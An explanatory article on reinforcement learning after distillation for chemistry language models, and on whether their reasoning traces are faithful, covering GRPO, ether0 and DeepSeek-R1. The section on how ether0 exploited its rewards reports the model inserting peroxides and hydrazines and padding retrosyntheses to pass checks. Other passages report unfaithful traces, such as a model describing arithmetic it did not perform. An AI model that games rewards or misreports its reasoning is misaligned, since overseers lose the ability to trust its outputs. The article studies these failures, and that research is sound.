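# Reinforcement learning for scientific reasoning in language models and the faithfulness of reasoning traces

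## What are reasoning traces, and why test them in chemistry?

A reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. In a typical chemistry example, the model receives the starting molecules of a reaction, writes a few hundred words about which parts react and how, and then gives the product it predicts. Developers often train such models first by distillation, in which the model learns to imitate traces from a stronger model, and then by reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for correct answers.

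Two questions about this recipe are still open: whether the reinforcement learning improves a model's scientific reasoning or only raises the rate of correct answers, and whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer. A chemist who reads a trace before spending laboratory time on a proposed synthesis assumes that it does show this, but a high test score doesn't establish that.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a trace. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model typically writes that it needs the third side, gets 13 cm from the Pythagorean theorem, and adds the three sides to reach 30 cm. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why writing the steps down helps. A language model does a limited amount of computation in each pass through its network,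 so a single pass cannot take more steps when a problem needs more. Text that the model has already written feeds into the next pass, so the model can store a partial result and continue from it. This is a good reason to expect traces to contribute to the model's answers, but the sentences that a human finds informative may not be the ones that contribute.

### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on example texts, which it learns to reproduce piece by piece. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) says this stage mainly teaches format and the beginnings of instruction-following. Distillation applies SFT to the outputs of a teacher model, so a student model learns to copy the teacher's traces as well as its answers, whether they are right or wrong.

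In reinforcement learning (RL), a model samples several outputs, a scoring rule assigns each a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those with higher rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind several chemistry models, scores each attempt against others at the same question. A reward is called verifiable if a program or a fixed check computes it. For example, a program can compare the model's answer to a sum with the correct one, or run tests on software it wrote. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why* that fine-tuning teaches form, while RL with verifiable rewards teaches judgment. Much of the dispute is over whether "judgment" is the right word. In self-training, a close relative of RL, a model trains on those of its own outputs that have passed a check, usually from one fixed batch of samples.

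Science looks like a promising area for this method. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), who built a chemistry model named ether0, point out that many scientific solutions are much easier to check than to find. For example, measuring how well a given molecule dissolves in a laboratory test is far easier than designing a molecule with a chosen solubility.

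Most verifiable rewards are outcome rewards, which depend on the final answer and not on the content of the trace. A process reward depends on the steps or claims in the trace. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training the developer's first reasoning model with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was placed between designated tags. With such a reward, a trace full of false statements gets the same reward as a sound one if both lead to the same answer.

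This is also why a rising score is hard to interpret. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish three ways to reach a correct answer: recall of text seen in training, learned association, and reasoning, which they define as a search through intermediate steps whose number and direction depend on the problem. A model that has seen three problems of some type may have to reason through a fourth, but after ten thousand, pattern completion may be enough to solve the next one. Accuracy alone does not show whether the model reasoned or completed a pattern.

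### Molecules as text

SMILES notation writes a molecule's structure as a line of text. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is `CCO`, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen in a row, with the hydrogens left implicit. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses mark a branch, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring. Lower-case letters stand for atoms in aromatic rings, so benzene is `c1ccccc1`. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is `CC(=O)O`. Its last part, `C(=O)O`, is a carboxylic acid group, an example of a functional group, which is a recurring arrangement of atoms that governs how a molecule reacts. Language models can read SMILES as ordinary text, and Narayanan and colleagues note that the strings are short compared with DNA sequences or the files that describe crystals.

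Three tasks recur in this research. In forward reaction prediction, the model receives the starting molecules and writes the main product. In retrosynthesis, it receives a target molecule and writes starting materials that would make it. In the third task, it writes the SMILES of a molecule from a description in words.

Scoring needs care because one molecule has many valid strings. `CCO`, `OCC` and `C(O)C` all describe ethanol. Evaluators therefore use RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, to rewrite the predicted and recorded strings in a single standard form, a step called canonicalization. They then usually check whether the two strings are identical. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran et al., 2026) applies this exact-match rule to reaction products and gives no partial credit. An answer with one misplaced atom is marked wrong, as is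 an invalid string or a missing answer.

Exact match measures agreement with the patent record, which is close to chemical correctness but not the same. The strictness of the rule matters little. When Aneesh and colleagues rescored their models while ignoring salts, the arrangement of atoms in space, and forms of a molecule that differ only by a shifted hydrogen, accuracy rose by roughly two to four percentage points. Missing information is a bigger problem. Their benchmark, USPTO-50k, holds about 50,000 reactions from US patents and often omits the reagent that drives the reaction. Of its 5,000 test prompts, 1,439 list no reagents. A model that answers "no reaction" to such a prompt scores zero. Aneesh and colleagues regard this answer as a genuine error, though a chemist given the same prompt might be more forgiving.

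Retrosynthesis fits the rule less well because a target usually has more than one good route. Narayanan and colleagues instead require that every proposed starting material be purchasable and that a separate model predict the target from those materials. This reward can be computed automatically, but errors in the prediction model carry over into it.

### Correct, grounded, faithful, plausible

Discussions of traces easily confuse four properties. An answer is correct if it matches the record or the known solution. A trace is grounded if the input, the answer or known facts support its claims. It is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues say a faithful explanation should identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate, but need not spell out every internal computation. A trace is plausible, by the definition in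 *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding".

Any one of these can hold while the other three fail. The table below shows variations on the triangle problem, whose correct answer is 30 cm. The silent correction from 16 to 13 is based on an illustration by Barez and colleagues, and the other cases are hypothetical.

| What happens | Correct | Grounded | Faithful | Plausible |
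|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trace has 16 for the third side, then 13 without comment, and ends at 30 | yes | no | no | no |
| The model guesses 16 for the third side and adds; the whole trace is "5 12 16 33" | no | no | yes | no |
| The trace lists true but idle facts (12 is even, 13 squared is 169), and the answer is 31 | no | yes | no | no |
| The model copies 32 from a hint in the prompt; the trace is a smooth derivation with a third side of 15 and no mention of the hint | no | no | no | yes |

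Real cases are usually more mixed. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Chem-R, a chemistry model trained with RL. Working from a description, Chem-R produced exactly the right molecule, which contains no nitrogen, after a trace that said it had nitrogen atoms. The opposite is also common. On the same task, most of Chem-R's wrong answers followed traces in which Li and colleagues detected no invented functional group.

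For a case where only faithfulness fails, the best-known example comes from arithmetic. Barez and colleagues recount a finding by Lindsey and colleagues about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model combined addition features with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When a user asked how it had got the result, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The sum was right, the school method does give 95, and a reader would find nothing to object to. (The description came after the answer, so strictly it was not a trace, but a trace can have the same gap.)

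Text in a trace can also affect the answer without explaining anything to a reader. Chem-R's traces contain half-finished SMILES fragments, and when Li and colleagues replaced these with wrong structures, some correct answers became wrong. Text is called load-bearing if altering it changes the answer. This is a weaker property than full faithfulness, but the fragments seem to be closer to the model's computation than the fluent prose around them.

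Barez and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether the reasoning in a faithful trace must be correct. They list soundness, meaning correct reasoning, among four conditions they call jointly necessary, but they also write that it is not a strict requirement, because the model itself may reason incorrectly. The looser reading is more useful, because anyone trying to correct a model would want an accurate record of its mistakes.

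Faithfulness is also the hardest of the four to measure. A program can check correctness and human readers can judge plausibility, but nobody can directly observe the process that a faithful trace should reflect, so researchers rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

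### An amide coupling from the training data

Aneesh and colleagues distilled their reaction predictors from Kimi K3, an open-weight model that wrote a trace for each of 40,000 training reactions. Their appendix prints one of these in full. The reaction joins a carboxylic acid to an amine, a molecule with a reactive nitrogen group, and the product is an amide:

```
acid     O=C(O)c1cc([N+](=O)[O-])c(Sc2c(Cl)cncc2Cl)s1
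amine    Nc1cccc2cnccc12
product  O=C(Nc1cccc2cnccc12)c1cc([N+](=O)[O-])c(Sc2c(Cl)cncc2Cl)s1
```

The amine, 5-aminoisoquinoline, has two nitrogen atoms. The capital `N` at the start of its string is attached to the ring system, and the lower-case `n` is part of a ring. In the product, the capital `N` is next to the carbon of the former acid group, where the acid had its `O`, and the ring nitrogen has not changed.

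Most of the trace is consistent with this. It identifies an amide coupling with loss of water, and in its step-by-step mechanism the "aniline-type nitrogen", the one outside the ring, attacks the acid's carbon. A few lines later, a paragraph on what each reagent does wrongly gives the ring nitrogen as the attacking atom. The ring nitrogen has no hydrogen to lose, so a bond there would leave a charged compound instead of the neutral amide on record. The answer after the trace is still correct. Aneesh and colleagues point out the error and kept it in the training data.

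The prompt to Kimi K3, the teacher, included the product, and the training example ends with the recorded product whatever the teacher wrote. The teacher's text therefore explains a known result. It cannot be a faithful account of how the teacher predicted the product, because the teacher did not predict it. Kimi K3 also did some hidden reasoning before writing the explanation, and the student was not trained on that reasoning. The student learns to write this kind of text and then a product, without being given the product. Only experiments on the student can show whether the text helps to determine the product.

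The reaction also shows how little a correct answer may require. Replacing the `(O)` at the start of the acid's string with the amine's whole string in parentheses gives the product, character for character. The reaction is an acylation, a class that makes up 8,733 of the 40,000 training examples, so a student has plenty of opportunity to learn the substitution. It might also learn the chemistry, but exact match would give the same score either way.

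### What a molecular graph can settle

A SMILES string defines a graph whose points are atoms and whose lines are bonds. RDKit can therefore check a claim that a molecule contains a carboxylic acid by searching the graph for that group. Few other kinds of reasoning in ordinary language can be checked against a formal object like this. Li and colleagues built their test on such checks. Their program extracts the functional groups that a trace attributes to the molecules in a task, then looks for each one in the input, the predicted molecule and, if there is one, the reference answer. A group found in none of them counts as a fabrication, so no human or language model has to judge.

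The amide coupling shows the method's limits. 5-Aminoisoquinoline does contain a ring nitrogen, so a search for functional groups would probably miss the false sentence. To catch it, a program would have to compare the graphs before and after the reaction and see which nitrogen had gained a bond. Claims about the order in which electrons move are even harder to check, because neither graph records that order. Li and colleagues say that their detector does not certify a complete chemical argument.

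A molecular graph can show that a trace is grounded, but not what produced the answer, so a grounded trace may still be unfaithful. The graph does make experiments on faithfulness much cleaner. A researcher can replace a true functional group in a trace with one that is certainly absent from the molecule, let the model finish, and see whether the answer changes. In a medical trace, it could take a specialist just to decide whether such a replacement had made a true statement false.

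## How does reinforcement learning after distillation work?

The recipe draws heavily on R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the developers first trained a base model of 671 billion parameters with RL alone, without any imitation, sampling 16 outputs for each question. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

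For R1, the developers therefore added a small imitation step before RL. They gathered thousands of R1-Zero traces that ended in correct answers, had annotators rewrite some in a conversational style, and had a language model rewrite more in the same way. They trained the model on these traces with SFT, then applied RL, then did a second round of each. They chose the new style to please users. R1 often writes "I", where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek-AI concedes that this vivid style may "elicit unwarranted trust" and attributes it mainly to its own engineering. A student that imitates R1 picks up the same style, so a thoughtful tone in the student's traces is weak evidence about how it computes.

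DeepSeek-AI also tested whether a smaller model does better by imitating R1 or by going through RL itself. It used SFT on about 800,000 examples to train six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and ran more than 10,000 steps of RL on a 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family. The distilled model of the same size scored higher on every benchmark reported. It scored 72.6% on AIME, against 47.0% for the RL-trained model, and 62.1% against 55.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-AI concluded that distillation is the economical choice for small models, but that surpassing the best existing models may still take larger base models and more RL.

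The comparison is uneven because R1 had already been through RL at about twenty times the size, so the distilled student received the results of that training without needing the compute for it. Size may not fully explain the difference either. In early experiments, RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters gave no meaningful gain on AIME, yet a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3% with RL, against 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek-AI did not run RL on the distilled models, though it expected this to help substantially, and left the experiment to others. Many took up the general approach, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who calls R1 "quite influential".

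### The four stages of ether0

ether0, which the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse released in June 2025, is a useful case because its developers documented nearly every step. They started from Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 24 billion parameters, and assembled 640,730 problems (the conference version by Narayanan and colleagues reports 577,790). The problems cover 375 tasks, from changing a molecule's solubility to picking the molecule with a given scent, and every answer is a molecule or a reaction. Training alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning.

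| Stage | Method | Material | What the developers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT | 14,021 shortened R1 traces | valid notation and relevant reasoning; wrong answers stayed in |
| 2 | RL on separate specialist models | the problems of one task or a few related ones | the answer and its format |
| 3 | SFT of a single model | 186,010 specialist outputs, plus the traces from stage 1 | the answer, the trace's readability and, for some tasks, unwanted chemical groups |
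| 4 | RL on all tasks | the whole problem set, much of it reworded | the answer and its format, with a late bonus for cleaner molecules |

In stage 1, Narayanan and colleagues gave R1 a sample of the problems and recorded its traces. On many tasks R1 solved fewer than 1% of them. Its own RL data had included only about 10,000 chemistry questions, all multiple choice, which is quite different from writing out molecules. Keeping only correct answers would have left very little data, so the team left accuracy for later. As a starting point for RL, they wanted a model that wrote a trace followed by a valid SMILES string.

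The Mistral model then shortened R1's traces, because sampling long traces takes up most of the time in RL and the extra text had not made answers more accurate in early experiments. Its instructions included keeping phrases such as "Let me check...". When ether0 writes such a phrase, it may be checking something or reproducing a pattern from its training text.

In stage 2, the team divided the problems among separate training runs because they differed so much in difficulty, and this let the team tune the settings for each run. Narayanan and colleagues count seven specialists, although their table of settings lists eight runs. One specialist handled all the multiple-choice questions, and another handled three tasks that specify a molecular formula. The shortest run took 167 steps and the longest 6,417.

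For stage 3, the team collected correct outputs from throughout each specialist's training and kept at most the two latest per problem. Some traces had deteriorated during RL, so the team used a language model to grade them and dropped the bad ones. The grading prompt covered typos, formatting and relevance, and included the instruction "do not analyze the accuracy of scientific claims". A readable trace with false chemistry could therefore enter the training set if its answer was right.

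One pass of SFT on these outputs merged the specialists into a single model, and stage 4 trained that model on all of their tasks at once. The final run took 434 steps, each with 768 problems and four outputs per problem, or about 1.3 million outputs. It used 384 Nvidia H100 chips for four days. A language model had reworded three quarters of the problems to help ether0 handle unfamiliar phrasing.

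This sequence makes it harder to measure what RL adds. The model that enters stage 4 was distilled from specialists trained with RL in stage 2, so comparing it with the finished ether0 leaves out whatever RL contributed there.

### From rewards to a change in the model

GRPO needs only a reward for each output. For a problem $x$, the model samples a group of $G$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_G$, each consisting of a trace and an answer. A program assigns them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of output $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

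$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model samples four outputs and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The correct output gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training then makes the first output more likely and the other three less likely.

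Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output receives the same advantage. If the correct output contains a sentence describing an attack on the wrong nitrogen, that sentence still receives 1.73. A sound deduction in one of the wrong outputs receives −0.58. Over many problems, text that helps should appear more often in correct outputs and become more likely overall, but text that merely accompanies correct answers also becomes more likely.

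The full objective turns these advantages into an update. In the form that Narayanan and colleagues use, training raises the following quantity, averaged over problems:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \left[ \min\left( \rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i \right) - \beta D_{i,t} \right]$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

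Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in output $i$, and $y_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version that produced the samples. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the probabilities that the two versions give to $y_{i,t}$ after the same preceding text $y_{i,<t}$, and it equals 1 before any update.

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, which limits how much one batch of samples can change the model. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token's probability was 0.50, the incentive to raise that probability in a correct output stops at 0.60, and the incentive to lower it in a wrong output stops at 0.40.

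The last term keeps the model close to a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually an earlier version of itself. $D_{i,t}$ estimates how much the two differ, measured by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta) - 1$. This estimate is zero when both models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

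These safeguards vary widely in practice. DeepSeek-AI set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in R1's first RL stage, which is so loose that the clip can never stop a probability from falling. For ether0, Narayanan and colleagues made one update per batch of samples. The ratio is exactly 1 during that update, so the clip has no effect in their algorithm as written. They set $\beta$ to 0.005. *LatentChem* (2026), which moves chemical reasoning out of written text, includes a GRPO stage with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and no drift penalty.

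GRPO's main attraction is that it needs fewer computing resources than the older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO usually trains a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from a partial output. GRPO uses the group average instead, which needs no extra memory. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that predicting the reward is especially hard for long traces, because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote first. In a test on mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did much worse than GRPO, but careful tuning brought it close.

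Both divisions in the formulas have side effects, however. A blog post, *links for july*, explains a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops them. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, where rewards barely vary. One correct output among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, whereas a correct output in a half-correct group gets 1. Dividing by each output's length gives a long wrong output a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so the model may learn to write longer outputs when it is wrong. *KDRL* (2025) avoids this by dividing by the total length of all outputs in the group.

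The second effect matters when interpreting a training curve. DeepSeek-AI present the growing length of R1-Zero's traces as a sign that the model learned to spend more time on reasoning, but the blog post suggests that the length term could account for some of the growth. It is unclear how far this applies to R1-Zero, because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length. It does apply to ether0's formula.

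### When all the answers get the same reward

If all four outputs are wrong, or all four are correct, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator in the advantage formula is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software has to guard against dividing by it.) Apart from the drift penalty, the model learns nothing from such a group, so GRPO can teach it only through problems that it sometimes solves.

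This is a serious constraint for hard chemistry problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of four outputs contains no correct answer about 96% of the time. If it never solves the problem, no number of groups will help. Stage 1 therefore matters even when most of its examples end in wrong answers, because producing valid molecules in the right format gives the model a chance of being right by luck.

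Reinforcement learning can sometimes get started from a few correct answers the model finds by chance. *ether0* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025), the post announcing the model of that name, describes a task with no examples to imitate. Accuracy stayed at 0% for about 100 training steps, then began to climb after a few correct answers appeared.

During ether0's training, groups with equal rewards made up as much as 90% of a batch. Discarding them and sampling until the batch is full takes about ten times as many samples at that rate. Narayanan and colleagues instead kept a list of useful problems, called a curriculum buffer. A problem enters the buffer when its group contains different rewards. Each new batch takes a set share of its problems from the buffer, a quarter or a half in most runs, and the rest from the full dataset. A problem leaves the buffer when a later group for it has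 equal rewards, whether the answers are all right or all wrong.

The buffer can run dry if the share is too high. Let $f_D$ be the fraction of equal-reward groups among problems from the dataset, $f_B$ the same fraction among problems from the buffer, and $c$ the share of each batch that comes from the buffer. New problems arrive at a rate proportional to $(1-c)(1-f_D)$ and old ones leave at a rate proportional to $c f_B$. The buffer keeps its size only if

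$$c \le \frac{1 - f_D}{1 - f_D + f_B}$$

With $f_D = 0.7$ and $f_B = 0.5$, for instance, the limit is 0.375. To exceed this limit, the team filled the buffer in advance with problems that had been useful in earlier experiments.

They tested the buffer by training the reaction-prediction specialist with and without it. About 30% of groups were informative at the start of both runs. With the buffer, that share quickly rose to 50–60% and later stayed above 40%, while without it the share fell to nearly 20%. Accuracy on held-out problems also rose faster with the buffer. Because the buffer concentrates training on problems the model sometimes solves, it probably does more to make the model solve those consistently than to help it with problems it has never solved.

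Partial credit is another source of signal, but it can train the model to do the wrong thing. *LatentChem* adds 1 point for filling in the answer tags, 0.5 for an answer of the right type, such as a valid SMILES string, and 2 for a correct answer. Suppose four answers all use the tags, but none is correct and only one is valid. Their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 1, and their advantages are 1.73 for the valid answer and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as if the valid answer had been correct. Rewarding valid strings may make sense early in training. But later gains in reward could still reflect better notation more than better chemistry, and the reward curve alone would not show which had improved.

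### Computing a reward for a molecule

During most of its RL, ether0 received a reward of 1 if its output had the right format and its answer passed the task's test, and 0 otherwise. The one exception was in stage 2, when the specialist for formula-based tasks received 0.5 for a molecule that had the right formula but failed the other conditions. Some tests reflect the chemistry more closely than others.

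Predicting reactions, converting systematic names to structures, and finding a molecule from a description are tasks with recorded answers, so the reward requires an exact match after canonicalization. For properties that no program predicts well, such as scent or toxicity, the developers wrote multiple-choice questions from experimental data, and the reward requires the model to choose the option that matches the measurement.

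A third task is to work out a molecule's structure from its formula and the organism that produces it. This information rarely determines the structure, so the reward also accepts molecules similar to the one on record. Similarity is the number of small fragments the two molecules share divided by the number found in either, and it must be at least 0.7.

In solubility editing, the model receives a molecule and has to raise or lower its solubility, say tenfold, sometimes while keeping its core ring structure intact. A set of neural networks called KDESol estimates the new molecule's solubility, and RDKit checks the structural conditions. No laboratory measures the new molecule, so the reward depends on KDESol's estimate.

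The program checks that the starting materials in a retrosynthesis answer can be bought by looking each one up in manufacturers' catalogues. The developers stored these catalogues in a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that never rejects a member but occasionally accepts a non-member. The Molecular Transformer, a separate model specialised in predicting reactions, must predict the target from these materials.

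Narayanan and colleagues describe all their questions and answers as based on physical experiments, which is true of the recorded reactions and measured properties but harder to accept for two other tasks. Another model scores the solubility edits, and the team generated the retrosynthesis targets by applying standard reaction templates to purchasable fragments. A rising reward on these two tasks shows that the trained model's answers increasingly agree with software, and how far this reflects better chemistry depends on how accurate the software is.

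### How ether0 exploited its rewards

The gap between a test and its purpose was clearest when a task asked for any molecule with a given formula. For example, C2H6O2 is the formula of both ethylene glycol (SMILES string `OCCO`), which is used as antifreeze, and an explosive peroxide (`COOC`), in which the two oxygens are joined to each other. A program that counts atoms gives both the same reward. In training, the model inserted peroxides to use up the required oxygens. It also added hydrazines, groups with two linked nitrogen atoms, because they raised the predicted solubility.

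The developers tried to block such answers with handwritten rules, machine-learning models and an existing score for drug-likeness, but found that all of them could be exploited. Comparing answers with known chemistry worked better. The developers collected molecules that chemists had very probably made, for example because a database listed a laboratory test on them, and cut these into ring systems and small neighbourhoods of atoms. For many of the tasks that accept more than one molecule, an answer now has to consist entirely of pieces found in that collection. This check also rejects any good molecule with a new ring system.

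Retrosynthesis had its own loopholes, according to the notes to an interview in Latent Space's *Automating Science* with Andrew White, who jointly supervised the project. The model added nitrogen gas, which anyone can buy, to reactions in which it played no part. It also proposed acid–base reactions that moved a single atom, so the "synthesis" began with something almost identical to the target. To close the loophole, White eventually built a catalog described in the notes as "a ridiculous catalog of purchasable compounds".

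RL made these answers more common because they passed the training test as written. A researcher who saw only the reward would have recorded an improvement.

The filter based on known pieces still allowed undesirable groups that are common in chemistry, such as nitro groups (a nitrogen with two oxygens), which ether0 attached far too often. The developers therefore removed answers with nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines and a few other features from the distillation data for several tasks. In the last 50 steps of stage 4, they also gave a bonus of 1 to correct answers without these features.

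They intended the bonus to encourage cleaner molecules without penalising the rest, but in GRPO it does penalise the rest. If all four answers in a group are correct but only one is clean, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the advantages are again 1.73 for the clean molecule and −0.58 for each of the others. The three correct molecules with a nitro group become less likely, just as if they had been wrong. That is probably acceptable here, but it shows that the effect of a reward in GRPO depends on the other answers in the group.

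### Training on a fixed batch instead

The RL described so far is online, meaning that the model keeps producing new samples as its weights change. Two methods that need less compute learn from samples collected beforehand.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the simplest kind of self-training, draws several outputs per problem and applies SFT to the correct ones. DeepSeek-AI used it between R1's two RL stages, collecting about 600,000 reasoning examples. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes this step as consolidating the reasoning while restoring R1's general abilities. Stage 3 of ether0 is a variation that fine-tunes one model on outputs from several others.

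The method is closer to RL than it may seem. *KDRL* derives the update for REINFORCE, one of the simplest RL algorithms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over outputs $y$ that the current model samples, $r$ is the reward for each, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in weights that would make $y$ more likely. If $r$ is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones, the wrong ones contribute nothing and the update is ordinary SFT on the correct samples. The first step of rejection-sampling fine-tuning therefore points in the same direction as REINFORCE. Later steps differ because REINFORCE samples again from the changed model, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps using a fixed batch from the earlier model.

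Unlike rejection sampling, GRPO also subtracts the group mean. In the group with one correct output, rejection sampling trains on that output and ignores the other three, whereas GRPO also makes the three wrong ones less likely. When all four are correct, rejection sampling trains on all of them and GRPO learns nothing.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does use wrong answers. It learns from a fixed set $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, each with a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$ for the same problem. In chemistry, these could be a correct and an incorrect prediction of the same reaction. Let $q(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how much more likely an output $y$ has become than it was under the reference model. Training lowers the loss

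$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma \left( \beta \log \frac{q(y_w)}{q(y_l)} \right) \right]$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the model must change before the loss falls appreciably.

At the start of training, $q(y_w)$ and $q(y_l)$ are both 1, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. If training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the ratio of $q(y_w)$ to $q(y_l)$, so it can also fall while both outputs become less likely, if the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

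DPO needs no new samples and no reward program during training. With a molecule-designing model, a chemist can therefore check the fixed batch and remove the peroxides before training starts, and the model can't find a new loophole partway through. But it also can't discover correct answers missing from the batch, the way ether0 did after scoring zero for 100 steps. Developers can reduce this trade-off by sampling a fresh batch after each round, which moves either method towards online RL.

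*KDRL* and *Distill Until Divergence* (2026) combine distillation and RL in a single training objective instead of running one after the other. *Distill Until Divergence* adds a distillation signal to parts of each output, while GRPO still scores the whole output. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in 80.8% of tasks with this combination and in 62.0% with GRPO alone. The experiments covered shopping, household tasks and web search, where each step is an action that changes what happens next. The steps in a chemical reasoning trace don't act on an outside environment, so the gain may not carry over.

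## How much accuracy does reinforcement learning add after distillation?

In studies that report accuracy both before and after RL, RL adds between 0 and about 24 percentage points. The clearest figures come from three studies, which all used GRPO on a model that had first imitated a larger model's traces. *Chem-R* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers nine kinds of chemistry task. *MolReasoner* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to describe molecules in words and to generate molecules from descriptions. *MAT-PREF* (Leung, Kim and Park, 2026) trains two models to choose which element to substitute in a crystal.

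| Model (base model) | Task | Test set | After distillation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chem-R (Llama-3.1-8B) | reaction prediction, exact match | official benchmark split | 69% | 82% |
| Chem-R (Llama-3.1-8B) | reagent selection, multiple choice | official benchmark split | 50% | 69% |
| Chem-R (Llama-3.1-8B) | reaction yield, two classes | official benchmark split | 85% | 85% |
| MolReasoner (Qwen2.5-7B) | describing a molecule, BLEU-4 | about 3,300 molecules | 27.0 | 32.3 |
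| Mat-Pref (Qwen3-8B) | substitution, familiar crystal families | 89 questions | 44.9% | 65.2% |
| Mat-Pref (Qwen3-8B) | substitution, unseen crystal families | 282 questions | 47.9% | 71.6% |
| Mat-Pref (Qwen3-8B) | substitution, new property | 510 questions | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Mat-Pref (Llama-3.1-8B) | substitution, familiar crystal families | 89 questions | 49.4% | 70.8% |
| Mat-Pref (Llama-3.1-8B) | substitution, unseen crystal families | 282 questions | 57.8% | 73.4% |
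| Mat-Pref (Llama-3.1-8B) | substitution, new property | 510 questions | 55.3% | 60.0% |

MolReasoner's gain is the hardest to interpret as an improvement in chemistry. BLEU-4 measures how many short runs of words a description shares with a reference text, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The RL reward was mostly an average of six such overlap measures, including BLEU-4, so training optimised the test score directly. When the developers rewarded only METEOR, another of the six, METEOR rose while the BLEU and ROUGE scores fell. As a control, they also ran RL that rewarded only the correct use of answer tags. This left BLEU-4 unchanged, so the gain did not come from better formatting.

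On the reverse task, writing a molecule from a description, the fully trained MolReasoner produced exactly the recorded molecule in 7.5% of cases. A Llama model trained on descriptions and molecules without reasoning traces did so in 7.4%, although MolReasoner's molecules resembled the recorded ones more closely.

### ether0 from stage to stage

ether0 is missing from the table because Narayanan and colleagues published its accuracy at each stage as curves. After the first round of imitation, accuracy on many tasks was very low. Every task then improved substantially while the specialist models went through RL. Merging the specialists by SFT preserved most of these gains, but accuracy fell on some tasks, including solubility editing and writing a molecule that contains given functional groups. The final round of RL made up these losses, and the finished model matched or beat the specialist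 on every task.

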